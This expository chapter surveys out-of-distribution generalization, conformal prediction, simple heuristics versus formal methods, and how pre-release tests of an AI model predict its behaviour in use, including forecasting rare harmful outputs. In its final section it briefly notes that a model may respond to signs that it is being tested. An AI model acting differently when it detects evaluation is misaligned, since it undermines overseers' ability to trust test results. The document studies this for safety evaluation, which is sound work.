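A guarantee is still possible when a few requests are of a completely new kind. In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) prove a version that ignores events rarer than the tolerated error. If 0.5% of the new requests are of a kind that March could not produce, the filter might mislabel all of them, using up half of the 1% error the company tolerates. The company then needs about twice as many labels as before. But if 5% of the new requests are bank transfers, the theorem gives no guarantee, however many March labels the company has.

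All this assumes that the right label for each request stays the same. If so, and if the company knows the new mix, it can also estimate the filter's new error from old labels by weighting each medical request in the sample by 20 and every other request by 0.61 (60% divided by 98%). The estimate will be less precise than the sample size suggests, because it depends heavily on a few requests. A common rule of thumb, used in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019), calculates the effective sample size as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For 1,000 March requests of which 20 are medical, this comes to about 120.

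Outside the support of the training data, there are no examples to reweight, so the learner's inductive bias determines its predictions. Many neural networks are built from units called ReLUs, whose output is made of straight pieces. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) explain in *Exactness at Inference* that such a network continues in a straight line beyond its data. It can therefore extrapolate a straight line correctly, but not a curve, however closely it fitted that curve in training.

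### A bound from the distance between distributions

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that requires neither overlap nor unchanged labels. One of their examples is a spam filter that learned from one group of people's email and now has to work for someone else. The bound is

error on new cases ≤ error on old cases + D + λ

For any two candidate rules, we can compare how often they disagree on old cases with how often they disagree on new ones. D is the largest difference between these two rates for any pair. λ is the smallest sum of old error and new error that any candidate achieves, so it measures how well a single rule could do on both distributions. If the filter's error in March is 0.5%, D is 3% and λ is 1%, then its error on the new requests is at most 4.5%.

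The proof compares the filter with the candidate that achieves λ, called the best joint rule. On new cases, the filter is wrong only where the best joint rule is wrong or the two disagree. They disagree on new cases at most D more often than on old ones. On old cases, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these error rates and D gives the bound.

The company can estimate D without labelling any new requests, by training a program to tell old requests from new ones. Roughly, the worse the program does, the closer the two distributions are. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) explains that estimating λ, however, usually takes at least some labelled cases from the new distribution, and that transfer may fail even when D is zero. Suppose the requests stay the same, but a new law changes which ones are allowed, and 30% of the labels flip. Then D is zero, but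 λ is at least 30%, because every rule is wrong about each flipped request either before or after the change.

If the company has a few labelled cases of the new kind, it can choose the rule with the smallest weighted average of error on the old cases and error on the new ones. Giving the new cases more weight makes D and λ matter less, but makes the rule depend more on a small sample. In experiments on classifying texts as favourable or unfavourable, Ben-David and colleagues did better with an intermediate weight than with old cases alone, new cases alone, or equal weight for every case.

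The bound is often too loose to use because D depends on the worst pair of candidates, even if the learner would never choose either. Aaronson and colleagues give the example of a network that learns to tell photos of cats from photos of dogs. By coincidence, the top-left pixel is red in every training photo but yellow in every new one. Nobody expects this to matter, but suppose the candidates include "always cat" and "cat if the top-left pixel is red, otherwise dog". These two rules agree on every training photo and disagree on every new one, so D is 100% and the bound does not rule out the network being wrong every time. The overlap theorem does not help either, because photos with a yellow top-left pixel are outside the training support.

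### Rules that use few features

The colour of one pixel seems harmless because we assume that neither the true rule nor the network's rule uses it. Aaronson and colleagues turn this thought into a theorem. They describe each case by n features and suppose that the true rule depends on at most k of them. The learner considers only rules that also use at most k. Leaving out a constant and a logarithmic factor, the number of examples it needs is

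(d + k log n)/ε

where d is the VC dimension of the rules that use any particular k features. With that many examples, it is very probable that every such rule that fits all of them has an error of at most ε. This holds on the old distribution and on every new one that agrees with it on the features that the true rule or the learned rule uses. On all other features, the new distribution can differ as much as it likes.

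The term k log n arises because the learner does not know in advance which features matter. There are at most n^k ways to choose k features from n, and the logarithm of n^k is k log n. With a million features and rules that use ten, this term is about 138, and doubling the number of features adds only about 7.

The proof relies on the fact that whether the two rules agree about a case depends only on the features that one of them uses. If those features have the same distribution as before, the rules disagree as often as before, and the guarantee from the 1980s limits how often they disagree. The features must have the same joint distribution. If the filter uses language and topic, Welsh requests about chemistry must be as common as they were in March, as must Welsh requests and chemistry requests overall. Another version of the theorem requires only overlap on these features, but the number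 of examples needed grows as it did for medical requests.

Learning can fail to transfer even when the training and new distributions agree on the features that the true rule uses. Aaronson and colleagues give an example. Suppose each case has two features that are either 0 or 1, and the right label is simply the first feature. The second feature is 0 throughout training. The rule "give the first feature if the second is 0, and its opposite if the second is 1" fits every training example. If the second feature is always 1 in the new distribution, this rule is wrong every time, even though the distribution of the first feature hasn't changed. A network that swapped the labels "cat" and "dog" whenever the corner pixel was yellow would fail in the same way.

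To tell whether the guarantee covers a particular new distribution, we have to know which features the true rule and the learned rule use, even though the learner does not need to know which features the true rule uses. We can read the learned rule's features off a short formula, but identifying them is much harder for a large neural network, because nearly every input can affect the output a little. We also seldom know which features the true rule uses, because that rule is what we are trying to learn.

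The theorem also assumes that someone has described the world in suitable features. No rule for recognising cats uses only ten pixels, so the features for photos must be more abstract. For the grue problem, Aaronson and colleagues use time and kind of stone as features. "Emeralds are green" then uses one feature and "emeralds are grue" uses two, so a preference for few features favours green. Goodman would reply that people with other basic features would count differently. A second set of theorems covers rules that depend on a few weighted sums of features, so rotating the axes does not affect the result. But replacing "green" with "grue" is not a rotation, so the choice of features remains an assumption.

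Aaronson and colleagues also tried the idea on census data. They trained a simple statistical model on Californians to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, then tested it on Texans. The data had 711 columns, and a penalty controlled how many of them the model used. The table gives accuracy, averaged over high and low earners.

| Columns used | Californians not used in training | Texans |
|---|---|---|
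| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 449 | 87.7% | 86.2% |
| 672 | 87.7% | 82.9% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

As the number of columns rose from 102 to 702, accuracy hardly changed in California but fell by more than nine points in Texas. Ordinary overfitting would have lowered accuracy in California too. The models with more columns also used some columns whose distributions differed more between the two states. This fits the theorem but does not test it directly, because nobody knows which columns the true rule uses and the researchers compared the states one column at a time. The Californian results alone gave almost no reason to prefer 102 columns to 702.

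### Relations that hold across environments

Data from several environments, such as hospitals or countries, can help identify which features are safe to use. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) proposed looking for features whose relation to the outcome is the same in every environment.

Suppose we want to estimate wheat harvests from rainfall and the local price of wheat. Rain affects the harvest, and in a free market the harvest affects the price, so a low price is a good sign of a large harvest. If the government fixes the price, we can no longer use it to estimate the harvest, but rain affects the crop as before. Peters and colleagues show that, in the models they study, the relation between an outcome and its direct causes stays the same in every environment, as long as the environments do not differ in how the outcome comes about.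 Switching to a variety of wheat that needs less water would violate this condition.

Their method tests every set of features and rejects any set whose relation to the outcome differs detectably between environments. It then reports only the features common to all the remaining sets. The user can set in advance the probability that every reported feature is a direct cause.

How much the method finds depends on how much the environments differ. If every region in the data has a free market, the relation between price and harvest may look just as stable as the relation between rain and harvest. There is then no reason in the data to prefer rain, and the method may find nothing. As with the red pixel, we cannot tell whether a feature matters if it has never varied independently.

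In 2019, Martin Arjovsky and colleagues adapted the idea to neural networks in a method called "invariant risk minimization". A network first turns each case into a set of features, and a final step turns these into a prediction. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) explains that the method looks for features for which the same final step is best in every environment. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of networks that seem to detect disease in chest X-rays but instead recognise marks that hospitals leave on the images. If the link between marks and disease differs between hospitals, no final step that relies on the marks can be best in all of them.

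The overlap theorem works for any features, causal or not, provided the right label for each case stays the same. Fokoué's argument that any guarantee of out-of-distribution performance must encode causal structure therefore seems too strong for mild shifts.

### Moving a causal effect to another population

Researchers who have measured a treatment's effect in an experiment on one population may want to know its effect in another, where they can observe but not experiment. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim call this problem transportability. In *External Validity* (2014), they complain that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". In their view, the literature lists reasons why results might fail to carry over but rarely states the conditions under which they would.

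Researchers can make their assumptions explicit by drawing a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect and a marker wherever the populations might differ. Suppose a drug trial took place in one city and we want to predict the drug's effect in another. Arrows run from the drug and from age to recovery. A single marker points at age, which means the cities may differ in how old their people are but not in how the drug affects people of a given age. We can then predict the effect in the second city by reweighting the trial results by age. If the drug cured 60% of younger patients and 20% of older ones, and the trial had equal numbers of both, it cured 40% overall. In a city where 80% of patients are older, we should expect it to cure 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 20%, or 28%.

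*The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) includes a similar-looking diagram that leads to different advice. There, researchers have not recorded age, only something that depends on it. Suppose they recorded who has a pensioner's travel card, and fewer patients in the second city have one. If the cities have the same age distribution and the cards are just more expensive in the second city, the 40% carries over unchanged. Reweighting by cards would treat the second city as younger than it is and make the drug look too effective. The card figures would be the same if the second city really were younger, so researchers cannot tell from them whether to reweight.

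If a marker points at recovery, meaning that the drug may work differently in the second city, the trial alone does not determine the effect there. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a way to decide, for any diagram of this kind, whether the effect carries over. The decision is reliable only if the diagram is accurate, and Pearl and Bareinboim stress that observational data alone cannot supply the diagram's causal assumptions. Those assumptions have to come from knowledge of the mechanism, such as the facts about liver enzymes that make rats a better guide to aflatoxin than mice.

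### How the methods performed in tests

Between 2010 and 2020, researchers published many methods for training networks to work in new environments, most based on some kind of invariance. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared eight of them with ordinary training, which pools the data from all environments and minimises the average error. They used seven collections of images, each with several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. In each test, they trained on all domains but one and measured accuracy on the one left out, training 45,900 networks in total.

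No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. With each method's settings chosen by its accuracy on the training domains, ordinary training reached 67.0%, invariant risk minimization 66.0%, and the best method 67.2%.

Results on one of the collections suggest a reason. The collection consists of handwritten digits, artificially coloured so that the relation between image and label changes from domain to domain. When settings were chosen on the training domains, invariant risk minimization reached 51.8% accuracy and ordinary training 52.0%. When settings were chosen using results from the test domain, the figures were 70.2% and 58.5%. So invariant risk minimization could find a better rule, but the settings that would find it could not be identified from accuracy on the training domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that choosing settings, like training,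 requires an assumption about how the new domain relates to the old ones, and that such assumptions cannot be tested in advance.

Later comparisons mostly agree. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports that ordinary training is "hard to beat" and that researchers found similar patterns on a second large benchmark and in systems that learn from data held in many places. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), Dong, Li and colleagues tested eight newer methods for networks that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks and called the gains over ordinary training marginal. The eight methods did not include invariant risk minimization.

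Some of their gains were somewhat larger than "marginal" suggests. In diagnosing motor faults under new operating conditions, the best method reached 78% accuracy, compared with 70% for ordinary training. In recognising actions in an unfamiliar kitchen from video and sound, the best reached 65%, compared with 60% for ordinary training. But the method that did best in the kitchens came last on the motors, slightly behind ordinary training, so a user who cannot test on the new distribution does not know which method to pick. Networks trained on the new operating conditions themselves diagnosed nearly 100% of the motor faults correctly, so there was also plenty of room for improvement.

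The theorems about invariance apply only if the environments differ enough and the right relations stay fixed. These results are consistent with the theorems, but they show that such conditions are difficult to meet with real data and that a method's name is not evidence that it meets them.

### Prediction intervals under known and unknown shifts

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the 1990s on, attaches a reliable margin of error to the predictions of any method, rather than trying to improve them. Suppose the company predicts how many seconds the AI system will take to answer each request. It checks its predictions on 99 requests that it did not use to build the predictor, and sorts the errors by size. If the 90th smallest error is 4 seconds, it gives each new prediction a margin of plus or minus 4 seconds.

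If the new request is exchangeable with the 99 earlier ones, its error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100. The new error therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest of the old errors. If the predictor is very inaccurate, the intervals will be wide, but they will still contain the true time in at least 90% of cases. This share, called the coverage, is an average over all requests. The intervals might cover 95% of programming requests and only 50% of medical ones, so coverage can fall if the share of medical requests rises.

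Tibshirani and colleagues fix this for known shifts by weighting each error, much as the company weighted labels to estimate its filter's error. The weight is the case's probability under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old one. The margin is then the smallest error for which errors of that size or less have at least 90% of the total weight. The new case also has a weight, and the method treats its unknown error as infinitely large. If medical requests have grown from 2% to 40% of the traffic and only two of the 99 requests were medical, a new medical request has about 17% of the total weight. The other errors have only about 83%, so the interval is infinitely wide. This is reasonable because two medical requests are too few for a finite 90% interval under these assumptions.

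One experiment tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, using 5,000 random splits of the data and aiming for intervals that contain 90% of new measurements. Without a shift, ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2%. When the mix of test conditions changed, its coverage fell to 82.2%, but the intervals stayed the same length, so their length did not reveal the drop. Coverage under the shift was 90.8% with the correct weights and 91.0% with weights estimated by training a program to tell old conditions from new ones.

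The weighted guarantee requires that outcomes depend on the recorded conditions in the same way as before, and that the new distribution produces only cases the old one could. The weights must also be exact or nearly so, as *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) points out. Estimating them was easy with five recorded conditions but is much harder for requests that vary in thousands of respects. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes related methods for changes in the mix of outcomes, and a guarantee for unweighted intervals if the shift is small enough. All of these require some knowledge of the shift.

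If the shift is unknown, coverage can fall to zero. Suppose every bank transfer takes 30 seconds longer than the company predicts. Its intervals of plus or minus 4 seconds will miss every time, and no weighting of the old errors can prevent this, because none of them came from a transfer. A few timed transfers would help much more. If the company times nine that are exchangeable with later ones, it can use the largest error as its margin, and the interval will have at least a 90% chance of covering the next transfer.

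## Simple heuristics compared with formal methods

The methods designed for new environments rarely beat ordinary training by much, even though they also use information about which environment each example came from. More surprisingly, psychologists and forecasters have found that a heuristic, a simple rule that deliberately ignores some of the available information, sometimes predicts better than a method that uses all of it. This seems to contradict Good's theorem that we can't expect free evidence to make our decisions worse.

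### Bias, variance and noise

Suppose the company sends transfers through two banks and wants to predict how many seconds each transfer will take. The true average is 10 seconds at one bank and 12 at the other, and the times at each bank have a variance of 36. The company doesn't know these figures and has timed only four transfers at each bank. Ben predicts that the next transfer will take the average of the four times measured at its bank. Anna ignores the bank and predicts the average of all eight times.

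The expected squared error of either method is a sum:

error = bias² + variance + noise

Noise is the scatter of individual transfers around the true average, which neither method can remove. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, define the other two terms, bias and variance, by imagining every sample the company might have drawn. Bias is the difference between the truth and the method's average prediction over these samples. Variance measures how far the predictions from single samples scatter around that average.

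Ben's method has no bias, and its variance is 36/4, or 9. Anna's predictions average 11 seconds, which is one second off for each bank, but their variance is only 36/8, or 4.5.

| Method | Timed transfers per bank | Bias² | Variance | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own bank's average (Ben) | 4 | 0 | 9 | 36 | 45 |
| Average of all times (Anna) | 4 | 1 | 4.5 | 36 | 41.5 |
| Own bank's average (Ben) | 100 | 0 | 0.36 | 36 | 36.36 |
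| Average of all times (Anna) | 100 | 1 | 0.18 | 36 | 37.18 |

With four transfers per bank, Anna does better than Ben by ignoring a real difference. Their methods perform equally well at 18 transfers per bank, and Ben's is better with more than that.

Gigerenzer and Brighton found the same trade-off in London's daily temperatures for the year 2000. They fitted polynomial curves to random samples of 30 days. More flexible curves fitted the sampled days better, but a fairly stiff curve, of degree four, predicted the other days best. They then invented a place whose true temperature curve had degree three. Degree-two curves predicted temperatures there better than degree-ten curves did, even though only the degree-ten curves could match the true curve.

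### Take-the-best

Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein proposed take-the-best in 1996 as a model of how people judge which of two things ranks higher in some respect, such as which of two German cities has more inhabitants. The person knows some yes-or-no cues, for instance whether a city has a soccer team in the top league. A cue's validity is the share of correct answers it gives among the pairs for which it gives any answer. The procedure is:

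1. Look up the most valid cue that you have not yet tried, for both cities.
2. If one city has the feature and the other does not, stop and choose the city that has it.
3. Otherwise return to step 1, and guess if no cues are left.

If both cities have a soccer team but only one is a state capital, the person chooses the capital. Cues further down the list can't change this answer, even if they all favour the other city.

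Multiple regression, the standard statistical method for such tasks, gives every cue a weight and sets all the weights together so that the weighted sum fits the data as closely as possible. Tallying is a compromise that counts the cues in favour of each option, weighting them equally.

In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared these methods on 20 data sets, with questions such as which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) report the averages in *Simple heuristics*. "Fit" is accuracy on the cases the researchers used to set up each method, and "prediction" is accuracy on cases they held back.

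| Method | Cues looked up | Fit | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Take-the-best with cues in random order | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression had the best fit but lost nine points on new cases, while take-the-best lost only four and finished three points ahead. That lead is modest, but decision theorists whom Gigerenzer's group asked had expected take-the-best to do five to ten points worse than regression.

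Take-the-best seems to gain its advantage by ignoring how the cues depend on each other. If nearly every state capital has a soccer team, the soccer cue adds little once we know that a city is a capital. Regression accounts for this overlap, but estimates of such overlaps vary a lot between small samples. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe a version of take-the-best that considers the overlaps when it orders the cues. This version fits known data better than the original, but it predicted worse in the city task.

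They also compared the two versions in two artificial environments, and each version won in one. Variance accounted for almost all of the difference both times. The original lost in the environment that seemed to suit it, where the cues were unrelated and their importance fell off so steeply that take-the-best had no bias. So we can't tell whether a heuristic will win just by checking that its assumptions are true.

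Sample size also affects which method does better. *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (Parpart, Jones and Love, 2018) reanalysed one of the 20 data sets, on house prices, and found that take-the-best beat regression with 20 training cases but lost to it with 100.

### Last week's figure against Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used what people typed into the search engine to estimate the share of American doctor visits that were due to flu. Its engineers chose 45 variables from 50 million search queries. In its first test, on data from 2007 and 2008, its estimates had a 0.97 correlation with the official ones. It then missed the swine flu outbreak of 2009. Google enlarged the model to about 160 variables, and the new version overestimated flu visits in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. Google closed the service in 2015.

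*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) compares Google Flu Trends with a simple rule, which predicts that this week's share of doctor visits related to flu will equal last week's, the latest official figure. From March 2007 to August 2015, this recency rule was wrong by 0.20 percentage points on average, and Google Flu Trends by 0.38. These calculations used the final official figures, which include later revisions. With the figures available to forecasters at the time, the errors were 0.27 and 0.42. A regression on the same single figure had an average error of 0.24, slightly lower than the rule's.

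Relying on the most recent data helps when conditions change, because older data describe conditions that no longer hold. Suppose the share of flu visits jumps from 2% to 5% and stays there. One week later, the latest figure is 5%, while the average of the last ten weeks is 2.3%. If the true share had stayed the same and the weekly figures had only fluctuated randomly, the average would have been the better guide, because its variance would be a tenth of a single week's. Google's engineers had trained their model on years in which flu came in winter, but the swine flu spread in summer. News reports may also have led healthy people to search for flu.

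Katsikopoulos and colleagues partly credit the rule's success to its having zero variance, because it has no adjustable numbers to estimate. But any random error in last week's figure carries over into the prediction. Using the rule means accepting this error in exchange for less bias after a change, the opposite of the trade Anna made.

In *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, the economist Jennifer Castle objects that the paper conflates simplicity with adaptability. One of the paper's own results supports her. The paper also tested the rule "predict the figure from the same time last year", which is just as simple, and found an average error of 0.73 points. The searches did contain some useful information, since David Lazer and colleagues had shown in 2014 that combining Google's estimates with the delayed official figures gave better results than either alone.

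### Where simple rules lose

Katsikopoulos and colleagues also cite the historian Allan Lichtman's tally of answers to 13 yes-or-no questions, which they credit with predicting every US presidential election since 1984. In 2024 it predicted that Kamala Harris would win, but she lost. Its record covered only about ten elections, and people tend to trust such small samples too much.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this tendency in the early 1970s. They told 95 students about two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and one with about 15, and asked which had more days in a year on which over 60% of the babies were boys. Most of them (53) said the numbers would be about the same. We should expect about 55 such days at the small hospital and 25 at the large one, because the proportion of boys varies more in small samples. The students apparently judged how closely a result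 resembles the expected 50% and ignored the number of births. Training did not remove the error. When Tversky and Kahneman asked research psychologists how likely a barely significant result from 20 people was to be significant again with ten new people, the median answer was 85%. A reasonable estimate is slightly below 50%.

Like take-the-best, this heuristic ignores some information. But the number of births is known and doesn't have to be estimated from noisy data, so ignoring it adds bias without reducing variance.

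Results from forecasting competitions are also mixed. In 1979 Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon found that simple methods did better than complex ones on 111 series of business and economic data. Katsikopoulos and colleagues cite a later review of 97 comparisons, which found that complexity raised errors by 27% on average. They list Makridakis's M4 competition of 2018 as further support for simple methods, but its winner combined a standard statistical method with a neural network.

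Complex methods won more clearly in the M5 competition of 2020. Its 5,507 teams predicted daily sales at Walmart over 28 days, for 42,840 related series. The winner averaged several models built from decision trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Its error was 22% lower than that of the best simple benchmark, a form of exponential smoothing, which is an average that gives older data less weight. Complex methods suited Walmart's data because they could learn from thousands of products at once how holidays and prices affect sales, which keeps the variance down. But only 7.5% of the teams beat the benchmark, so choosing a complex method was far from enough.

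Forecasts of world events can be used to compare language models with skilled people. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published results from ForecastBench, a continuing test on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081 (lower is better). The best language model in that test, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, which was better than the general public. The institute extended the models' past improvement in a straight line and estimated that they would match superforecasters in late 2026. This extrapolation assumes that further progress will be no harder than past progress.

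### Reference-class forecasting

In the 1970s, Kahneman was on a team writing a school textbook that expected to finish in about two more years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. About 40% had never finished, and the others had taken at least seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years to finish the book.

Reference-class forecasting means predicting from the record of similar cases and ignoring most of what is special about the present one. It works well against optimism because the record already includes the kinds of delays that nobody can foresee in a particular plan. But every case belongs to many classes, and the forecast can depend on which one is used. Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues studied 258 large transport projects and found that costs exceeded estimates by an average of 45% for rail and 34% for bridges and tunnels. A railway tunnel belongs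 to both groups, so its predicted overrun depends on which group the forecaster chooses.

Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. Narrowing the class lowers the bias but raises the variance. Suppose 6% of 1,000 earlier payment programs had a serious failure in their first year, while the true rate for programs run by an AI system is 10%. If the company has records of only ten AI-run programs, the 6% is the better estimate on average, and it stays better until the company has about 55 such records. In practice nobody knows the true rate, so nobody can calculate this threshold.

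With a hierarchical prior like the one for bags of marbles, a forecaster can combine the two frequencies instead of choosing one. But the forecaster still has to choose the larger group, because AI-run programs are also new software and AI products. This choice matters most when the classes give very different estimates, as they do in forecasts of an AI catastrophe.

### Heuristics as extreme priors

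Parpart and colleagues showed that tallying and take-the-best are limiting cases of Bayesian inference. Their derivation of tallying starts from ridge regression, which chooses the cues' weights to minimise

squared error on the data + θ × (sum of the squared weights)

With θ = 0, this is ordinary regression. Increasing θ pulls all the weights towards zero, which has the same effect as giving each weight a narrower bell-shaped prior centred on zero. Parpart and colleagues also assume that we know each cue's direction, for example that a higher place in the league never makes a soccer team less likely to win. They therefore cut off the half of the bell on the wrong side of zero.

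As the bell gets narrower, the data have less influence, and every weight approaches the same tiny value, about 0.8 times the width of the bell. We choose the option with the larger weighted sum, so only the ratios between the weights matter, and these approach 1. In the limit we are just counting cues, which is tallying. A very wide bell gives ordinary regression with the directions fixed. Take-the-best is the limit of a similar model with a different prior.

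They then tried the whole range of priors on the 20 data sets that Czerlinski and colleagues had used. A prior of intermediate strength predicted better than both tallying and regression in all 20, at every sample size. Once the researchers supplied the cues' directions, regression also beat tallying. So part of tallying's earlier advantage came from regression getting the direction of some cues wrong.

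This removes the apparent conflict with Good's theorem, which is about people who combine evidence with a prior they accept. Ordinary regression in effect uses no prior, so it gives too much weight to a small sample. Ignoring part of the sample can reduce the resulting error, but a suitable prior reduces it more. Parpart and colleagues conclude that ignoring information is never the best solution.

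That conclusion holds for someone who has the right prior. Some intermediate strength of prior was best in each data set, but a user has to choose the strength before seeing the new cases. With little data that choice is uncertain too, and with a new distribution the strength that suits the old data may be wrong. *Robust priors for regularized regression* (2020) builds tallying and take-the-best into regression in a similar way, so that the user can vary how far the data may override them.

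In another derivation, from *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), an ideal reasoner who is unsure how far to trust the cues does best by taking them in order of validity and stopping after a certain number. Under a further condition on the cues, this reasoner always makes the same choice as take-the-best, and the two agreed in all 26,696 simulated comparisons. They can disagree when the condition fails. So whether ignoring cues is ever ideal seems to depend on what we assume the ideal reasoner knows.

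### Partly true models

In *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2024) criticizes formal methods more generally. Bayesians assign probabilities to statements that are either true or false, but Ngo argues that people who reason well about complicated subjects mostly use models that are partly true.

The model of the Earth as a sphere is false, but it is close to the truth and very useful in astronomy. It is useless to someone looking for a place to ski, because it implies that every point on the surface is equally far from the centre, so that there are no mountains. Newton's mechanics has also been refuted, but it is much closer to the truth than Aristotle's. The probability that either theory is exactly true is about zero, so comparing only those probabilities doesn't show that Newton's is closer.

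Ngo also argues that Bayes' rule leaves out most of the work of science, which is constructing theories. A "bit" of evidence rules out half of the possibilities. If every doctoral student in fundamental physics had contributed even one usable bit, Ngo writes, physicists would have found a theory of quantum gravity long ago. They lack a good theory to test. Ngo therefore sees Bayesianism as a special case, for problems in which we already have all the relevant hypotheses and just one is exactly true. Ngo thinks nobody should be very confident about subjects for which nobody has a detailed model, such as superintelligence.

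Commenters on *Why I'm not a Bayesian* mostly attack the idea of partial truth. John Wentworth argues that if someone says a shop is "500 metres away", the useful question is how many metres off they are, and that this error is a distance, not a degree of truth. When a statement is vague, a Bayesian can assign probabilities to the things the speaker might have meant. Ngo responds that there may be no fact about what the speaker meant, as when a friend predicts that humanity will be extinct in 100 years but has never considered whether genetically engineered descendants would count as human. Wentworth replies that a Bayesian model can contain a quantity that stays uncertain even when we know every physical fact. Abram Demski defends degrees of truth as a way to handle paradoxes like "this sentence is false", but doubts that models are an alternative to statements, since we can describe any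 formal model in statements.

Sarah Constantin agrees with Ngo that people often can't apply Bayes' rule, because they have no agreed list of possibilities. But she adds that we usually care about the world, so at some point we have to ask whether the model fits it.

Wentworth seems right about vagueness, since the company can define "harmful" more precisely or measure a transfer's error in dollars. Ngo's point about missing hypotheses is stronger, because it is another form of the misspecified model problem. Ngo admits to having no definition of degrees of truth, and notes that the usual substitute in machine learning, a model's average error, depends on the cases we test it on.

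### Which conditions favour which method

Early work on tallying found that it does well when even the best weights leave at least half of the variation unexplained, there are at most ten cases per cue, and the cues overlap. These conditions make the weights hard to estimate or not worth estimating. A flexible method has the advantage when cases are plentiful and the process is stable, as at Walmart.

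Instability favours methods that adapt quickly, and these are often simple. Katsikopoulos and colleagues cite a comparison in which economists predicted government spending, which is very stable, better than simple rules did. The simple rules predicted volatile interest rates better, and the two were about equal for economic growth. A complex method could also adapt if it gave recent data enough weight, so instability is more a reason to use recent data than to use a simple method.

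Probabilities are worth calculating when the decision depends on how sure we are, as when the company decides how many transfers to test. Take-the-best picks a city but doesn't give the probability that it is the larger one.

If the new cases will come from the same distribution as the old ones, the company can hold back some of the old cases and use whichever method predicts them best. It can't do this for the first bank transfer, because it has no earlier transfers. The recency rule has nothing to copy, take-the-best has no validities for its cues, and regression has no data to fit, so all three depend on the company's reasons for treating some other kind of case as similar.

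## From tests of an AI model to its behaviour in use

Before a company releases an AI model, it tests the model on requests that its staff have chosen or written. After the release, users send their own requests. The tests are the sample, and the company has to infer from them how the model will behave in use. Training sets the model's parameters, so the model stays the same unless someone trains it further.

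A model's circumstances can change between testing and use. Users send far more requests than testers do, so they will send some that are too rare to appear in the tests. They also set longer tasks. If a model has a 0.1% chance of a serious mistake at each step, and the steps are independent, it will make at least one such mistake in about 18% of tasks with 200 steps. Many models now work as agents, using tools to run code or make payments, for instance, and some read what other agents have written. A test may also contain signs that it is a test, and the model may respond to them.

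### Rare requests

The earlier calculations from 1,000 harmless answers used one yes-or-no result per request. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at the AI company Anthropic, get more information from each request. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can get a harmless answer one time and a harmful one the next. The researchers call the chance of a harmful answer the request's elicitation probability. They estimate it by sampling many answers to the same request or, with less computation, by calculating the probability that the model gives one particular harmful answer.

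Suppose two systems each give harmless answers to the same 1,000 test requests. The riskiest request has a one in 100 chance of eliciting a harmful answer from the first system and a one in a billion chance from the second. The company has much more reason to worry about the first system, but it can't distinguish the two by looking at only one answer to each request.

Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds. The riskiest of n requests should then have a probability of roughly Q(n). A test with 1,000 requests gives estimates of Q(100) and Q(1,000) but not of Q(100,000), so Jones and colleagues extrapolate. They rely on extreme value theory, the part of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For a wide range of distributions, these values follow one of three patterns. The researchers assume the one called the Gumbel distribution, and convert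 each elicitation probability p into a score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Far enough into a Gumbel tail, the share of requests that score above ψ satisfies

ln(share above ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. At the score that corresponds to Q(n), the share is 1/n, and solving for Q(n) gives

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are positive constants that depend on a and b. Every tenfold increase in the number of requests therefore multiplies the logarithm of the risk by the same factor. In this invented example the factor is two thirds:

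| Number of requests | Elicitation probability of the riskiest | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | extrapolation |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | extrapolation |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | extrapolation |

Small risks also accumulate over many requests. If each of 10,000 requests has a one in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

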